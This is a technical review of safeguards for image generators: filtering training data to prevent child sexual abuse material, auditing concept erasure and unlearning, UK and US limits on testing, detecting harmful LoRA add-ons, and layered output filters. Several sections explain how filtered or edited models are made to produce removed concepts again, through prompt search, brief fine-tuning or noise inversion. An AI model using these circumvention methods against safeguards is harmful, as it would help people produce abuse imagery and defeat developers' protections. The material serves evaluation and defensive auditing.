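The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 excluded training images that an automatic classifier had scored as sexually explicit, but other researchers later found that the model still produced sexually explicit images, as Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) recount in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. In 2024, OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies pledged to follow recommendations from child-safety organisations, including one to keep images of children out of training datasets that contain adult sexual content. The pledge doesn't specify how a company should find those images or how many it may miss.

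### How much filtering changes

Developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much a filter contributed to a model's behaviour. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator several times on data that differed only in size and share of unsafe images. They then gave each model 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 meant to elicit unsafe pictures, and used a classifier to judge the results.

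| Training images | Unsafe training images | Unsafe share of training data, % | Unsafe share of generated images, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0 | 0 | 16.6 |
| 7.9 million | 96,000 | 1.2 | 20.6 |
| 8.2 million | 412,000 | 5.0 | 25.5 |
| 8.6 million | 829,000 | 9.6 | 26.4 |
| 1 million | 12,000 | 1.2 | 21.5 |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6 | 26.2 |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2 | 23.5 |

The proportion of unsafe images in the training data matters more than their number. When the same 96,000 unsafe images were included in a dataset an eighth the size, the share of the model's outputs that were unsafe rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. On harmless prompts, about 1% of every model's outputs were unsafe, so an ordinary user wouldn't notice whether the developer had filtered the training data.

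Removing every flagged image lowered the rate of unsafe outputs by only about a fifth, from 20.6% to 16.6%. To check whether the filter had missed too much, Friedrich and colleagues discarded every image that any of four classifiers flagged, 14.7% of the data, and the rate was still 13.6%. When they trained on real photographs from the web instead of the AI-generated images used earlier, the rate rose to 23.1%. "Unsafe" covers weapons and disasters as well as nudity and violence, so these figures don't measure how often a filtered model produces explicit images.

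The benefit of filtering also shrank when Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the fully filtered model a little on safe pictures, which raised its rate by 8.7 percentage points. This resembles the return of erased concepts after training on unrelated images. But the rise may instead have occurred because the fine-tuning pictures were real photographs, since a model trained on filtered photographs from the start also had a higher rate.

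### Finding every image of a child

Creţu and colleagues studied the filter that the child-safety organisations recommend. US law defines child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving someone under 18. Removing known abuse images from the training data isn't enough, because a model that has learned about children and adult sexual content separately may combine them. So a developer has to remove at least one of the two. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove images of children, since "sexually explicit conduct" is harder to define and so harder to filter.

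Researchers couldn't lawfully or ethically test for abuse images, so they used images of children wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. Like nudity, glasses change how a person looks and can affect whether viewers see the person as a child.

The filter has to recognise children in paintings, in the background and in partial views. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 detection methods on hand-labelled images. The best one combined a vision-language model with a keyword search of the captions, and found 93.9% of the images of children in CC3M, a public dataset of captioned web images. It also flagged 35.0% of the pictures that showed people but no children. On LAION-Face, a larger dataset of pictures with faces, the best method found 92.4%, but running it on the whole dataset would have taken an estimated 11,920 days. A method they could feasibly run found 87.3%.

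After filtering, an estimated 9,800 images of children remained in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face. Only about 7% of the images in CC3M show children, but the filter removed 27.2% of the dataset, so roughly three quarters of the removed images must not have shown children. Commercial generators are trained on billions of images, so a detector of this quality would leave millions of images of children in their training data.

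### Counting the tries

Creţu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions of both datasets. To compare them, they asked how many images someone would have to generate to get the unwanted concept at least once with a chosen probability $\alpha$. If each try succeeds with probability $r$, independently of the others, then all $n$ tries fail with probability $(1-r)^n$. The measure is the smallest $n$ for which

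$$1-(1-r)^n\ge\alpha,\qquad\text{so}\qquad Q_\alpha=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln(1-r)}\right\rceil .$$

Let $\alpha=0.95$. If a model produces the concept in 90% of tries, one try falls short of $\alpha$, but at least one of two tries succeeds with probability $1-0.1^2=0.99$, so $Q_{0.95}=2$. If filtering lowers the rate to 25%, the probability of at least one success is $1-0.75^{10}=0.944$ in ten tries and 0.958 in eleven, so $Q_{0.95}=11$. The filter prevents most of the successes, but someone who wants the image needs only nine more tries to have at least a 95% chance of getting it.

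The real results were close to this invented case. Creţu and colleagues counted an image as a success when a paid rater was at least slightly confident that it showed a child with glasses. For the filtered models, $Q_{0.95}$ was at most 12 on CC3M and 9 on LAION-Face, and an automated search for better prompts lowered these figures to 9 and 7. Twelve tries correspond to a success rate of about 23%.

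Filtering had a clearer effect on the apparent age of the people in the images. In images counted as successes, the youngest person looked about 7.5 years old on average with the unfiltered models and about 15 with the filtered ones. Raters can easily disagree about whether someone who looks 15 is under 18, so some successes may show young adults. The filter may therefore have worked better than it appears from the number of tries, at least against people who can only prompt the model.

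The measure is better at exposing a weak filter than at certifying a strong one. Suppose an auditor generates 900 images and none shows the concept. The success rate is then probably below about 3 in 900, and at that rate $Q_{0.95}$ is about 900. The test can't rule out success after a few thousand tries, which a determined person with a graphics card could make. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer should set a time limit, such as 20 years, and require

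$$t_1+t_2\,Q_\alpha\ge t_{\max},$$

where $t_1$ is the time needed to adapt the model and $t_2$ the time needed to generate and check one image. With a closed model, most users can't change the weights, so protection depends on a very large $Q_\alpha$. With an open model, adaptation itself would have to take about as much effort as training from scratch.

### After fine-tuning

Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 1,000 images of children in less than an hour. The fine-tuned models then needed as many tries as the unfiltered model on LAION-Face and one more on CC3M. The people in their images still looked about three years older than those in the unfiltered models' images. The filter also made no significant difference once a model had been tuned to depict one particular child, although that test used only three child actors and five raters.

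A better detector wouldn't solve this problem. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a Pokémon that appeared in November 2022, after the model's developers had trained it. The model couldn't draw the character from its name or from any of 20 descriptions. After fine-tuning on 200 pictures, it drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 images. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for a small cat, which might have helped, but a scrambled name worked nearly as well, succeeding in 85 of 100 images.

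Sprigatito is a fairly easy case, because it looks like a green cat and the model could already generate cats. Still, a small set of pictures was enough to teach the model a concept that had been entirely absent. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones. The claim about open models is slightly too strong, given the remaining difference in age in their results, but a developer who releases the weights shouldn't count on that difference.

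### Damage to related concepts

Removing images of children also removes everything else in them. Filtering made the LAION-Face model worse at generating playgrounds but did not affect the CC3M model in this way, probably because many CC3M images contain no people and enough empty playgrounds remained. When prompted for a mother, both filtered models generated women who looked older. The filtered LAION-Face model also generated women and mothers more often as paintings or other stylised images.

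Creţu and colleagues tried filters with fewer false alarms. These fixed two of the problems on LAION-Face but made playgrounds rarer and mothers more stylised on CC3M. A standard measure of overall image quality detected almost none of these effects and changed significantly in only two cases. Friedrich and colleagues report that filtering did not measurably reduce quality, but they also relied on averages over many prompts, which can miss damage to a few concepts.

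OpenAI trained a version of GLIDE without any pictures of people. According to Creţu and colleagues, its developers couldn't get the model to draw a person. Filtering that broadly seems to prevent misuse by prompting, but few people would want a general-purpose generator that can't draw people.

### How a model combines concepts

A generator can draw a bicycle under water even if its training data contained only bicycles on streets and fish in the sea. Guidance offers a simplified explanation. Let $a$ stand for "bicycle" and $b$ for "under water", and suppose that, for any given picture, the probability that it fits one description doesn't depend on whether it fits the other:

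$$P(a,b\mid x)=P(a\mid x)\,P(b\mid x).$$

If this also holds for the noisy latents, then Bayes' rule and the step from probabilities to noise predictions that ESD uses give

$$\epsilon(z_t,a,b)-\epsilon(z_t)=\big[\epsilon(z_t,a)-\epsilon(z_t)\big]+\big[\epsilon(z_t,b)-\epsilon(z_t)\big].$$

A model can learn how bicycles and underwater scenes each influence an image from different pictures, then add the two influences to generate an underwater bicycle. Real concepts also interact in ways that addition doesn't capture, since glasses have to sit on a face and water changes the light on a bicycle. The network's attention layers handle some of these interactions by letting each part of the picture draw on several words at once.

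A model can draw a combination of concepts without having a feature for that combination. For example, two models may each have one feature for bicycles and another for water, both harmless and useful for ordinary pictures. One model can draw a bicycle in the water, while the other always puts it on the beach. Measuring each feature on its own prompts gives the same result for both models. Looking for a dedicated feature doesn't help much either, because an SAE is unlikely to learn one if its training images never show the two things together.

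Friedrich and colleagues replaced the text encoder of the fully filtered model with one trained to avoid unsafe content. Its rate of unsafe images fell to 9.6%, so the encoder contributes to the problem. But when they found a direction for "unsafe" in the encoded prompts and removed it, the rate rose from 15.6% to 16.8%. They suggest that the image network assembles unsafe pictures from safe parts. They reached this explanation by ruling out others, but removing one direction from the encoded text doesn't exclude unsafe directions deeper in the network.

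Checking single features could still be useful if it showed that one of the two ingredients was missing, but this is hard to show for a filtered model. SAE-Audit compares an edited model with the original, and a filtered model has no original unless the developer pays to train an unfiltered version. An auditor could add noise to ordinary photographs of children and adults, run the model on them and train a linear probe to distinguish the two groups. If the probe succeeded, it might only be responding to size and proportions, which a network can detect without being able to draw a child.

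### What testers may lawfully generate

For most concepts, an auditor can check whether a model can produce a combination by asking for it and looking at the result. For child sexual abuse material (CSAM), running that test can be a crime. In the United States, attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful regardless of intent or success, according to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026). In the United Kingdom, making or possessing AI-generated CSAM is already illegal, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026). Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote in his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether models could produce such material, or faced significant legal risk.

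Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, lets the government make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. It covers tests of whether a technology can create prohibited material, including child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The regulations may attach conditions and make it an offence to break them. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. A company has no defence under the section until regulations are in place and the government has authorised that company.

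The same Act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a program made or adapted to create abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force as of August 2026. It is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse, and the factsheet states that it won't criminalise AI developers. But it will matter to auditors, because even reading the weights of such a program requires possessing it. The testing defence can cover possession too.

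These laws rule out ordinary prompting and most of the internal audits described earlier. Without authorisation, an auditor can't use SAE-Audit or the barrier search for abuse images, because both generate images of the concept. The laws also limit Creţu and colleagues, who can't check how well a child with glasses predicts the real case. They acknowledge that abuse images are more complex than their pictures, which show clothed people and usually a face.

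### Checking without generating images

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested whether activations can replace images, though for a different kind of model. Offenders often adapt an open generator with a LoRA and share only this small add-on. A platform that hosts thousands of them needs to know which ones someone trained on abuse images. The method, called Gaussian probing, works as follows:

1. Load the add-on $\Delta$ into the base model.
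2. Start from random noise $\nu_j$ and run the denoising steps without a text prompt.
3. Record the activation $H^{(t)}$ at a chosen layer at each of the $T$ steps, and never decode the result into a picture.
4. Average over the steps and over $m$ different starting noises:

$$\Phi(\Delta)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j).$$

A simple classifier then learns to separate the averages of harmful add-ons from those of harmless ones. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained 1,000 add-ons on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult pornography, varying the data and training settings. They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX. Authorised organisations also gave them lawful access to real CSAM add-ons, which they report the method detects reliably.

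On some models, a classifier that read compressed weights did better than Gaussian probing in the controlled tests. Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute this to traces of the particular training dataset, which wouldn't help with add-ons from elsewhere. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, are more optimistic about weights. They work at the UK AI Security Institute and wanted a check that doesn't run the model at all. In the simplest case, an add-on changes a weight matrix by

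$$\Delta W=\gamma\,w\,a^{\top},$$

so that whenever the layer's input contains the cue $a$, the add-on puts the direction $w$ into the output, with a strength set by $\gamma$. The leading left singular vector of $\Delta W$ recovers $w$ up to its sign and length, whatever the cue or the strength. Africa and colleagues compute this vector for each cross-attention layer and give the results to a classifier.

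Africa and colleagues used apparent age as a harmless stand-in for abuse imagery and trained 300 add-ons on faces. The classifier distinguished children, youths and adults with an average AUROC of 0.993. Since all the faces came from one dataset, differences between datasets can't explain the result. The vectors also didn't reveal the training settings, which answers part of the objection to using weights. But the classifier would presumably also label an add-on trained on ordinary family portraits as a child add-on. It detects one element of abuse imagery, and the researchers didn't test it on add-ons trained on such imagery.

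Both methods detect what someone trained an add-on to do. Suriyakumar and colleagues explicitly leave out harm that arises from combining add-ons or merging models. A filtered base model is similarly hard to check, because nobody trained it on the forbidden combination and there may be no trace of such training. No published study appears to have used activations alone to assess whether a filtered generator can combine children with sexual content.

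Researchers might be able to develop such a test using harmless pairs of concepts. They could train small generators on data that leaves out particular combinations, such as bicycles under water, and generate images to see which combinations each model can still draw. They could then look for an internal measurement that predicts whether a model can draw pairs that weren't used to develop the measurement. It would also have to work without prompts for the illegal combination, since entering one might already count as an attempt to generate it.

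## What a restored image proves

When an edited model draws a cat again, whether the image proves that the model could draw cats all along depends on what "removal" means and on how much of the cat came from the test.

### Four meanings of removal

Saying that a model no longer has what it needs to produce a concept can mean at least four things, and each calls for a different test:

1. The concept is absent from the model's outputs for some set of prompts.
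2. No probe of a given kind can read the concept from the model's activations.
3. The model is indistinguishable from one that never learned the concept.
4. Restoring the concept takes a lot of training images, searching or computing time.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, define the third meaning formally. Let $\mathcal A(D)$ be the model that training produces from a dataset $D$, $S$ the examples that the eraser $\mathcal U$ receives, and $S_{\text{full}}$ all the examples of the concept in $D$. The eraser succeeds if

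$$\mathcal U(\mathcal A(D),S,D)\;\approx\;\mathcal A(D\setminus S_{\text{full}}),$$

where $\approx$ means that both sides give nearly the same distribution of models. The comparison is between distributions because training involves chance, so there is no single correct result. Triantafillou and colleagues use the word "untraining" for the weaker aim of undoing the influence of $S$ alone. Untraining a hundred photographs of cats would leave a model that still draws cats, because it learned from thousands of others.

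This definition allows the edited model to produce the concept sometimes. A model trained without zebra images may still generate a zebra by combining what it learned about horses and stripes, so a model with zebras erased may do the same. The definition also requires a set of training images to leave out. Triantafillou and colleagues give edge detection as an example of an ability with no natural set to leave out, because a model can learn it from almost any picture. A single cartoon character is an easier case, and nudity probably falls in between, since a model also learns about skin and bodies from ordinary portraits and beach scenes.

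A model can meet one definition and fail another. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove this for image classifiers in *Erased, but Not Gone*. The last layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$. If $Wz=0$ for some nonzero vector $z$, then $W(h+z)=Wh$, so adding $z$ changes the activation but not the output. For example, if the last layer ignores the third number in the activation, (3, 2, 0) and (3, 2, 5) give the same label, but a probe can easily tell them apart. A probe can also miss a concept that a more flexible one would find, so methods that erase a concept from activations guarantee only that a chosen kind of probe, such as a linear one, can't find it.

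A restored image directly refutes a claim of the first kind of removal, provided the test used the kind of prompt the developer had in mind. For the third kind, an auditor also has to know whether a model that never learned the concept would have produced the image under the same test. For the fourth, the verdict depends on how much work the restoration took.

### The argument from frozen weights

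Most recovery tests change the prompt, the noise or the activations, but not the weights. This suggests a simple argument that the edited model must already have been able to draw a cat, because that ability has to be in the weights and the test didn't change them.

To see where the argument goes wrong, write the image as

$$x=G(\theta,\,c,\,z,\,u),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $c$ for the encoded prompt, $z$ for the starting noise, and $u$ for anything the tester adds to the activations. Freezing $\theta$ guarantees that the weights learned nothing during the test. It doesn't guarantee that the cat came from $\theta$, because $c$, $z$ and $u$ can also carry information about cats.

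The inputs used to restore a concept vary widely in how much information about it they can carry. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a new random seed contains nothing about the concept, and keeping the best of 24 attempts adds less than five bits. A learned word is a list of 768 numbers fitted to example pictures. SAE-Audit's vectors contain at most 3,840 numbers over three blocks, all computed from the original model's response to the concept. Noise found by running the sampler backwards from a picture contains 16,384 numbers, as many as the picture's own latent, so it has room for the whole picture. These counts are only upper limits, but because they differ so much, nudity that returns under a new seed is much better evidence that the model kept the concept than a parachute that returns from noise computed from a picture.

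SAE-Audit's vector has no layout, so the layout of a restored cat has to come from the model's weights. But it might come from what the model learned about four-legged animals in general. A model trained on dogs and foxes but never on cats might turn the same vector into a passable cat.

### A picture from an untrained network

*TINA+* provides the clearest counterexample to the argument from frozen weights. The method searches for noise from which an edited model will regenerate a given picture without any text. As a control, *TINA+* applies the search to an untrained network with random weights. An unconstrained search still made this network reproduce the target images. A classifier recognised Van Gogh's style in 60% of the results and Taylor Swift's face in 88%. The weights were random and stayed frozen throughout, so the pictures must have come from the search.

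The remedy is to keep the search close to the way diffusion normally behaves. With this constraint, the success rate on the untrained network fell to 0% for both nudity and Van Gogh's style. On edited models, the search still succeeded an average of 92% of the time for nudity and 67% for Van Gogh's style, each averaged over eight erasure methods.

This control rules out the possibility that the search produces the image by itself. The search may still work with a competent generator that was never trained on the concept. People routinely run the sampler backwards on their own photographs to edit them, and most of the people in those photographs don't appear in the model's training data. A model trained on everything except parachutes might regenerate a parachute just as well.

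The results for churches give some reason to suspect this. For seven of the eight erasure methods, the constrained search succeeded on 90% to 94% of images, while the success rate of the strongest text attack in the comparison ranged from 4% to 98%. All seven methods may have left what the model had learned about churches equally intact and differed only in how well they blocked text prompts. Alternatively, the search may mostly measure something that all the edited models share, such as a general ability to generate images.

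*TINA+* also reports that the noise for four erased concepts looks alike, while the activations the noise produces form a separate cluster for each concept. This is weak evidence that the models kept the concepts. Each concept was erased from a different copy of the model, so the clusters may reflect four different sets of weights. Even in a single model, a half-drawn church and a half-drawn parachute should produce different activations.

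A more demanding control would be easy to run. In Creţu and colleagues' tests, the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 couldn't draw the Pokémon Sprigatito from its name or any description, apparently because its training images didn't include the character. An auditor could run the constrained search on that model with pictures of Sprigatito. If the model regenerated the character as often as edited models regenerate churches, the high rates for churches would not be evidence that the edited models retained knowledge of them.

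### Comparing with models that never learned the concept

For small classifiers, it is practical to train the reference model that the third definition requires. Yong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and used seven methods to make it forget airplanes. They also retrained the network several times without airplanes. To see what each network still represented, they froze it and trained a new final layer, a linear probe, with all ten labels. In a separate test, they continued training the networks on five airplane pictures and counted the epochs (passes through the training data) until each network recognised 90% of new airplanes.

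The table shows results for the original network, the retrained ones and five of the forgetting methods. The similarity score is CKA, which is 1 when two networks' activations have the same geometry.

| Network | Airplanes recognised, % | Recognised by the probe, % | Similarity to retrained networks | Epochs to relearn | Runs that relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 98.2 | 0.58 | – | – |
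| Retrained | 0.0 | 45.1 | 0.80 | 44–48 | 7 of 10 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 46.0 | 0.52 | 4–5 | 3 of 3 |
| SSD | 0.0 | 70.2 | 0.60 | 25–35 | 3 of 3 |
| POUR-D | 0.0 | 70.2 | 0.63 | 15–16 | 2 of 3 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0 | 74.7 | 0.09 | – | 0 of 3 |
| POUR-P | 0.0 | 83.4 | 0.63 | – | – |

The probe recognised 45.1% of airplanes from the activations of a network retrained without airplanes, while guessing would give 10%. What the network learned about the other nine classes evidently helps to identify airplanes. An auditor who used 10% as the baseline would wrongly conclude that the retrained network had kept the class. Measured against 45.1%, SCRUB appears to have removed the class on this test, but POUR-P does not. This baseline may be slightly too high, because all these networks started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with other classes.

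Most of the retrained networks also learned to recognise airplanes from five pictures, so restoring the class this way doesn't show that a network had kept it. How quickly a network relearns the class is more informative. SSD and POUR-D took fewer epochs than any retrained network and ended up better at the other nine classes. SCRUB was the fastest, but afterwards it recognised nothing from the other classes, as would happen if it labelled every picture an airplane. A class can also be readable from a network's activations without being easy to restore. The probe read airplanes more easily from Amnesiac's activations than from SSD's, but Amnesiac never relearned the class.

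Retrained networks also differ from one another. Yong and colleagues used ten of them to establish a normal range for six measures of similarity, then checked the procedure on an eleventh. The eleventh was within the range on five measures and inconclusive on the sixth. Six of the seven forgetting methods were clearly outside the range on all six measures, and the seventh, POUR-P, was outside on four. When a network is inside the range, they record only that they detected no difference, not that it passed the test.

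An auditor should also check that a reference model can pass the audit. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small language models invented facts, then trained reference models on the same material without the facts to be forgotten. Their original audit required no detectable trace of the forgotten facts, little damage to the other facts, and a return to nearly the starting point after relearning. The reference models met the first requirement in 43 of 45 cases, the second in 11, the third in 7, and all three in only one.

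The thresholds were at fault, because even the models that had forgotten nothing failed the limit on damage in 41 cases. Yang and Yeung then set new thresholds from the reference models' own results and the normal variation between retraining runs. With these, the audit certified at least one edited model in 15 cases and none in the other 30.

### Restoring features in classifiers

Jang and colleagues' classifier experiment illustrates the problem of a reference model that isn't clean. They took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it on the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They then used each of twelve methods to make it forget birds, and restored the original classifier's bird features at one of three layers. For eight of the methods, this raised bird recognition above 80% at one or more layers. They conclude that most methods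 only suppress a class.

One of the eight was the supposed gold standard, in which Jang and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained network again without any birds. It recognised no birds before the features were restored and 95.7% to 99.6% of them afterwards, depending on the layer. On the other dataset, where the forgotten class was gas pumps, the rates after restoration ranged from 43.4% to 99.0%. They attribute the recovery to the pretraining, which had already given the network robust features for such classes. So by the third definition, this network can't serve as a model that never learned about birds.

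Inherited features alone also don't seem to explain why the final layer chose "bird", since it presumably never received a picture with that label during fine-tuning. The test's tenfold amplification may take the activation so far from the other nine classes that the network picks "bird" by elimination. Whatever the cause, the test restores birds as readily in a network fine-tuned without them as in networks made to forget them, so it can't show that the forgetting methods left behind anything from the bird pictures they were supposed to remove.

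The low restoration rates are just as hard to interpret. A network treated with the CF-K method recognised 12.2% of birds before the test but only 0.1% after the features were restored at the earliest of the three layers. With Bad-T, the rate fell from 9.5% to 0.5%. Jang and colleagues count these low rates in the methods' favour, even though both networks recognised some birds until the test interfered. EU-K, which resets whole layers, stayed at 0% throughout, and they take this as effective deletion. But a reset layer may no longer respond to the old features, in which case restoring them would do nothing even if earlier layers still distinguished birds.

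Jang and colleagues also warn that SAEs can extract features from networks with random weights. Finding a feature is therefore not proof of learning, and neither is getting a picture, since *TINA+* got pictures from an untrained network.

### What does not carry over to generators

Choosing one of ten labels takes only 3.3 bits of information, so even a crude intervention can supply all of it. A complete cat that fits its scene contains far more information, so restoring one with a small fixed vector is better evidence of retained knowledge than restoring a label. In this respect, the restored cats that human raters accepted in SAE-Audit's test are stronger evidence than the near-perfect rates for birds.

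Probe results are harder to transfer to generators. The activations in Yong and colleagues' test came from photographs of airplanes, and any reasonable network preserves much of what is in a photograph. A generator normally starts from noise and a prompt, so a probe might only be detecting the word "airplane" in the prompt. The 45.1% figure therefore can't serve as a baseline for generators.

The reference models are also much harder to make for large generators. Removing every airplane from CIFAR-10 is easy because they are all labeled, but nobody has a complete list of the cats in a web-scale dataset. Retraining a large generator is also expensive.

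SAE-Audit couldn't simply be repeated on the retrained generator. Generators trained from different random weights represent concepts along different directions, so the original model's cat vector would probably be meaningless in the retrained one. Starting both from the same partly trained model would keep their directions closer, but the retrained generator would then inherit whatever that model had already learned, as Jang and colleagues' retrained classifier did. The shared starting model would therefore have to be trained without cats. This approach may be practical only for small generators trained for the purpose.

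### Success and failure are unequal evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change an auditor's mind:

$$\frac{P(\text{kept}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{not kept}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{kept})}{P(\text{not kept})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{kept})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{not kept})}.$$

Suppose a test restores 55% of the concepts that models have kept and 5% of the concepts they don't have. The 55% would be SAE-Audit's rate with its relative ranking if all 67 edited models had kept their concepts. A success then multiplies the odds that the model kept the concept by $0.55/0.05=11$, while a failure multiplies them by $0.45/0.95$, or about 0.47. If the test restored 50% of the concepts that models don't have, a success would multiply the odds by just 1.1. A success is therefore much stronger evidence than a failure only if the false-alarm rate is low, and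 an auditor can't measure that rate without models that lack the concept.

Attempts to restore a concept often fail even when another method restores it easily. Shi and colleagues write that a failure is "never a certificate that the concept is gone". After ESD-u had erased nudity, their vector, applied at the blocks with the highest contrast, restored it in 8% of images. Copying the original model's activations into the same blocks never restored it, but fine-tuning guided by the original model did so in 76% of images.

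A test can also be too small to find anything. Yang and Yeung ranked how well an edited model predicted the forgotten facts against how well it predicted facts that no model had learned. With four facts of each kind, there are 70 possible ways to divide the ranks, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. Correcting for multiple comparisons across 20 edited models requires a p-value of 0.05/20, or 0.0025, to reject any of them. The test passed all 820 models, and would have done so however much they had retained. With 16 comparison facts, there are 4,845 possible divisions, and the same test rejected 498 models.

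Of the 322 models that passed the larger test, only 28% were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts, within the normal variation between retraining runs. Yang and Yeung also built models that kept the facts but lowered the scores of the corresponding answers by a fixed amount. In 12 of 45 cases, these models passed every check that didn't involve further training.

Even with good controls, a restored image shows only that the edited model needs less help to produce the concept than a model that never learned it. It doesn't show how much information about the concept remains or where it is in the weights.

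### Controls for a sound audit

SAE-Audit, Zhu's barrier search and *TINA+* each use some of the controls in the table, but none includes generators trained without the concept. The last column shows whether each control matters more when the test restores the concept or when it does not.

| Control | Error it rules out | Matters more after |
|---|---|---|
| Run the test on a model that has the concept but hides it, for example by lowering its score | Mistaking an insensitive test for evidence of removal | Failure |
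| Try other routes, longer searches and more cases, since a longer search nearly halved some barriers | Mistaking one blocked route or a short search for removal | Failure |
| Measure concepts that the edit should have preserved | Mistaking general damage for removal of one concept | Failure |
| Add random features or another concept's features at equal strength, as SAE-Audit does | Crediting the concept's features with an effect that any push would have | Success |
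| Run the test on an untrained network | Mistaking a picture supplied by the search for the model's own knowledge | Success |
| Run it on several models trained without the concept, including in pretraining | Mistaking general drawing ability or chance variation for a trace of the concept | Success |
| Fix the vectors and settings before testing on new images | Leaking the answer from the test image, or tuning the test to its own results | Success |
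| Use human raters and a detector that played no part in the search | Counting fur or brushstrokes as the whole concept | Success |
| Apply the pass mark to the models trained without the concept | Setting a standard that even a model without the concept would fail | Either |

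## Checking the filters around a model

A filter leaves the generator unchanged, so the model can usually still draw the concept. The auditor needs to know how often the filter misses an unwanted image and how often it blocks a harmless one. A developer can build a filter from the generator's internal features, or an auditor can use those features to find cases that another filter has missed.

### Prompts and finished images

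The filters that need the least compute check the prompt before generation starts. The simplest reject any prompt that contains a listed word, such as "nude", and a user can get around them by rephrasing. Trained text classifiers recognise more wordings. Latent Guard and GuardT2I, two research systems from 2024, use the text encoder's embedding of the prompt instead of its words.

All prompt filters classify a prompt before the model generates an image. Liu, Zhang and Long (2025), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, point out that the same prompt can be safe in one model and unsafe in another. A harmless-looking prompt can also produce an unsafe picture with some random seeds, and an offensive prompt can produce a safe one.

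Image filters avoid this problem by checking the finished picture. An early, openly released example is the Stable Diffusion safety checker from 2022. It uses CLIP to turn the picture into a vector $v$, compares $v$ with a fixed list of concept vectors $c_i$, and blocks the picture if any similarity is above that concept's cutoff $t_i$:

$$\max_i\big[\cos(v,c_i)-t_i\big]>0.$$

The checker blocks a picture if its similarity to a listed concept exceeds that concept's cutoff, for example a similarity of 0.24 with a cutoff of 0.20. A picture that resembles nothing on the list gets through, however objectionable it is. The checker runs only after the model finishes all its denoising steps, so the computing time spent on a blocked picture is wasted.

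### Filters in commercial services

Commercial services combine several filters. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a language model first checks whether the request breaks the company's policies. A second model, trained to reason about content policies, checks the text and any uploaded pictures that reach the generator, then checks the finished image before the user sees it.

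OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts written to produce prohibited images. For sexual content, the larger of the two new generators produced a safe image for 10.4% of the prompts, the filters blocked 89.1%, and an unsafe image got through for 0.52%. Across all categories, an unsafe image got through for 1.09% of prompts, compared with 1.64% for the previous version, a difference that was not statistically significant.

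The sample behind the 0.52% is probably small. All the percentages for sexual content fit a set of 193 prompts. If there were 193, only one unsafe image got through, and the true rate for such prompts could be nearly 3%. An automated grader labelled the results, and OpenAI warns that some labels may be wrong.

The card doesn't break the blocked prompts down by filter, so the prompt check may have stopped most of them before the image check ran. Suppose the prompt check misses 10% of unsafe requests and the image check misses 10% of unsafe images. Then 1% get past both if their errors are unrelated, but 10% do if both fail on the same cases. An auditor therefore has to run each filter on every case, including those that an earlier filter would have stopped.

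### Detecting unsafe images during generation

A detector that reads the model during generation can react to a picture before it is finished. Liu and colleagues illustrate why this might work. For the first denoising step, they gave Stable Diffusion a prompt for a girl covered in blood, then switched to a prompt for a dog on the grass. The finished picture still contained blood.

Their detector, Wukong, runs the first few denoising steps and stops just before the last cross-attention layer, which normally matches positions in the picture with the prompt's words. Wukong reverses the roles and matches seven fixed words, such as "violence" and "sexual", with positions in the unfinished picture:

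$$F=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_K\,\tau(s),\quad K=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad V=W_V'\,\varphi(z_t)$$

Here $s$ is the list of seven words, and $W_K$ and $W_Q$ are the generator's matrices. Training adjusts only the new matrix $W_V'$ and the layers that turn $F$ into a verdict. Liu and colleagues generated several images per prompt with different seeds and had vision-language models label each image. They report that Wukong is more accurate than text filters and about as accurate as image filters, while using much less computation.

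A detector that reuses the generator's matrices could become less reliable if a developer also edits the model. UCE changes $W_K$, so after nudity has been erased, the word "sexual" might no longer match the right parts of the picture. If the model then produced nudity by some other means, the detector might miss it. A developer who combines the two safeguards should give the detector a copy of the original matrices and test it on the edited model.

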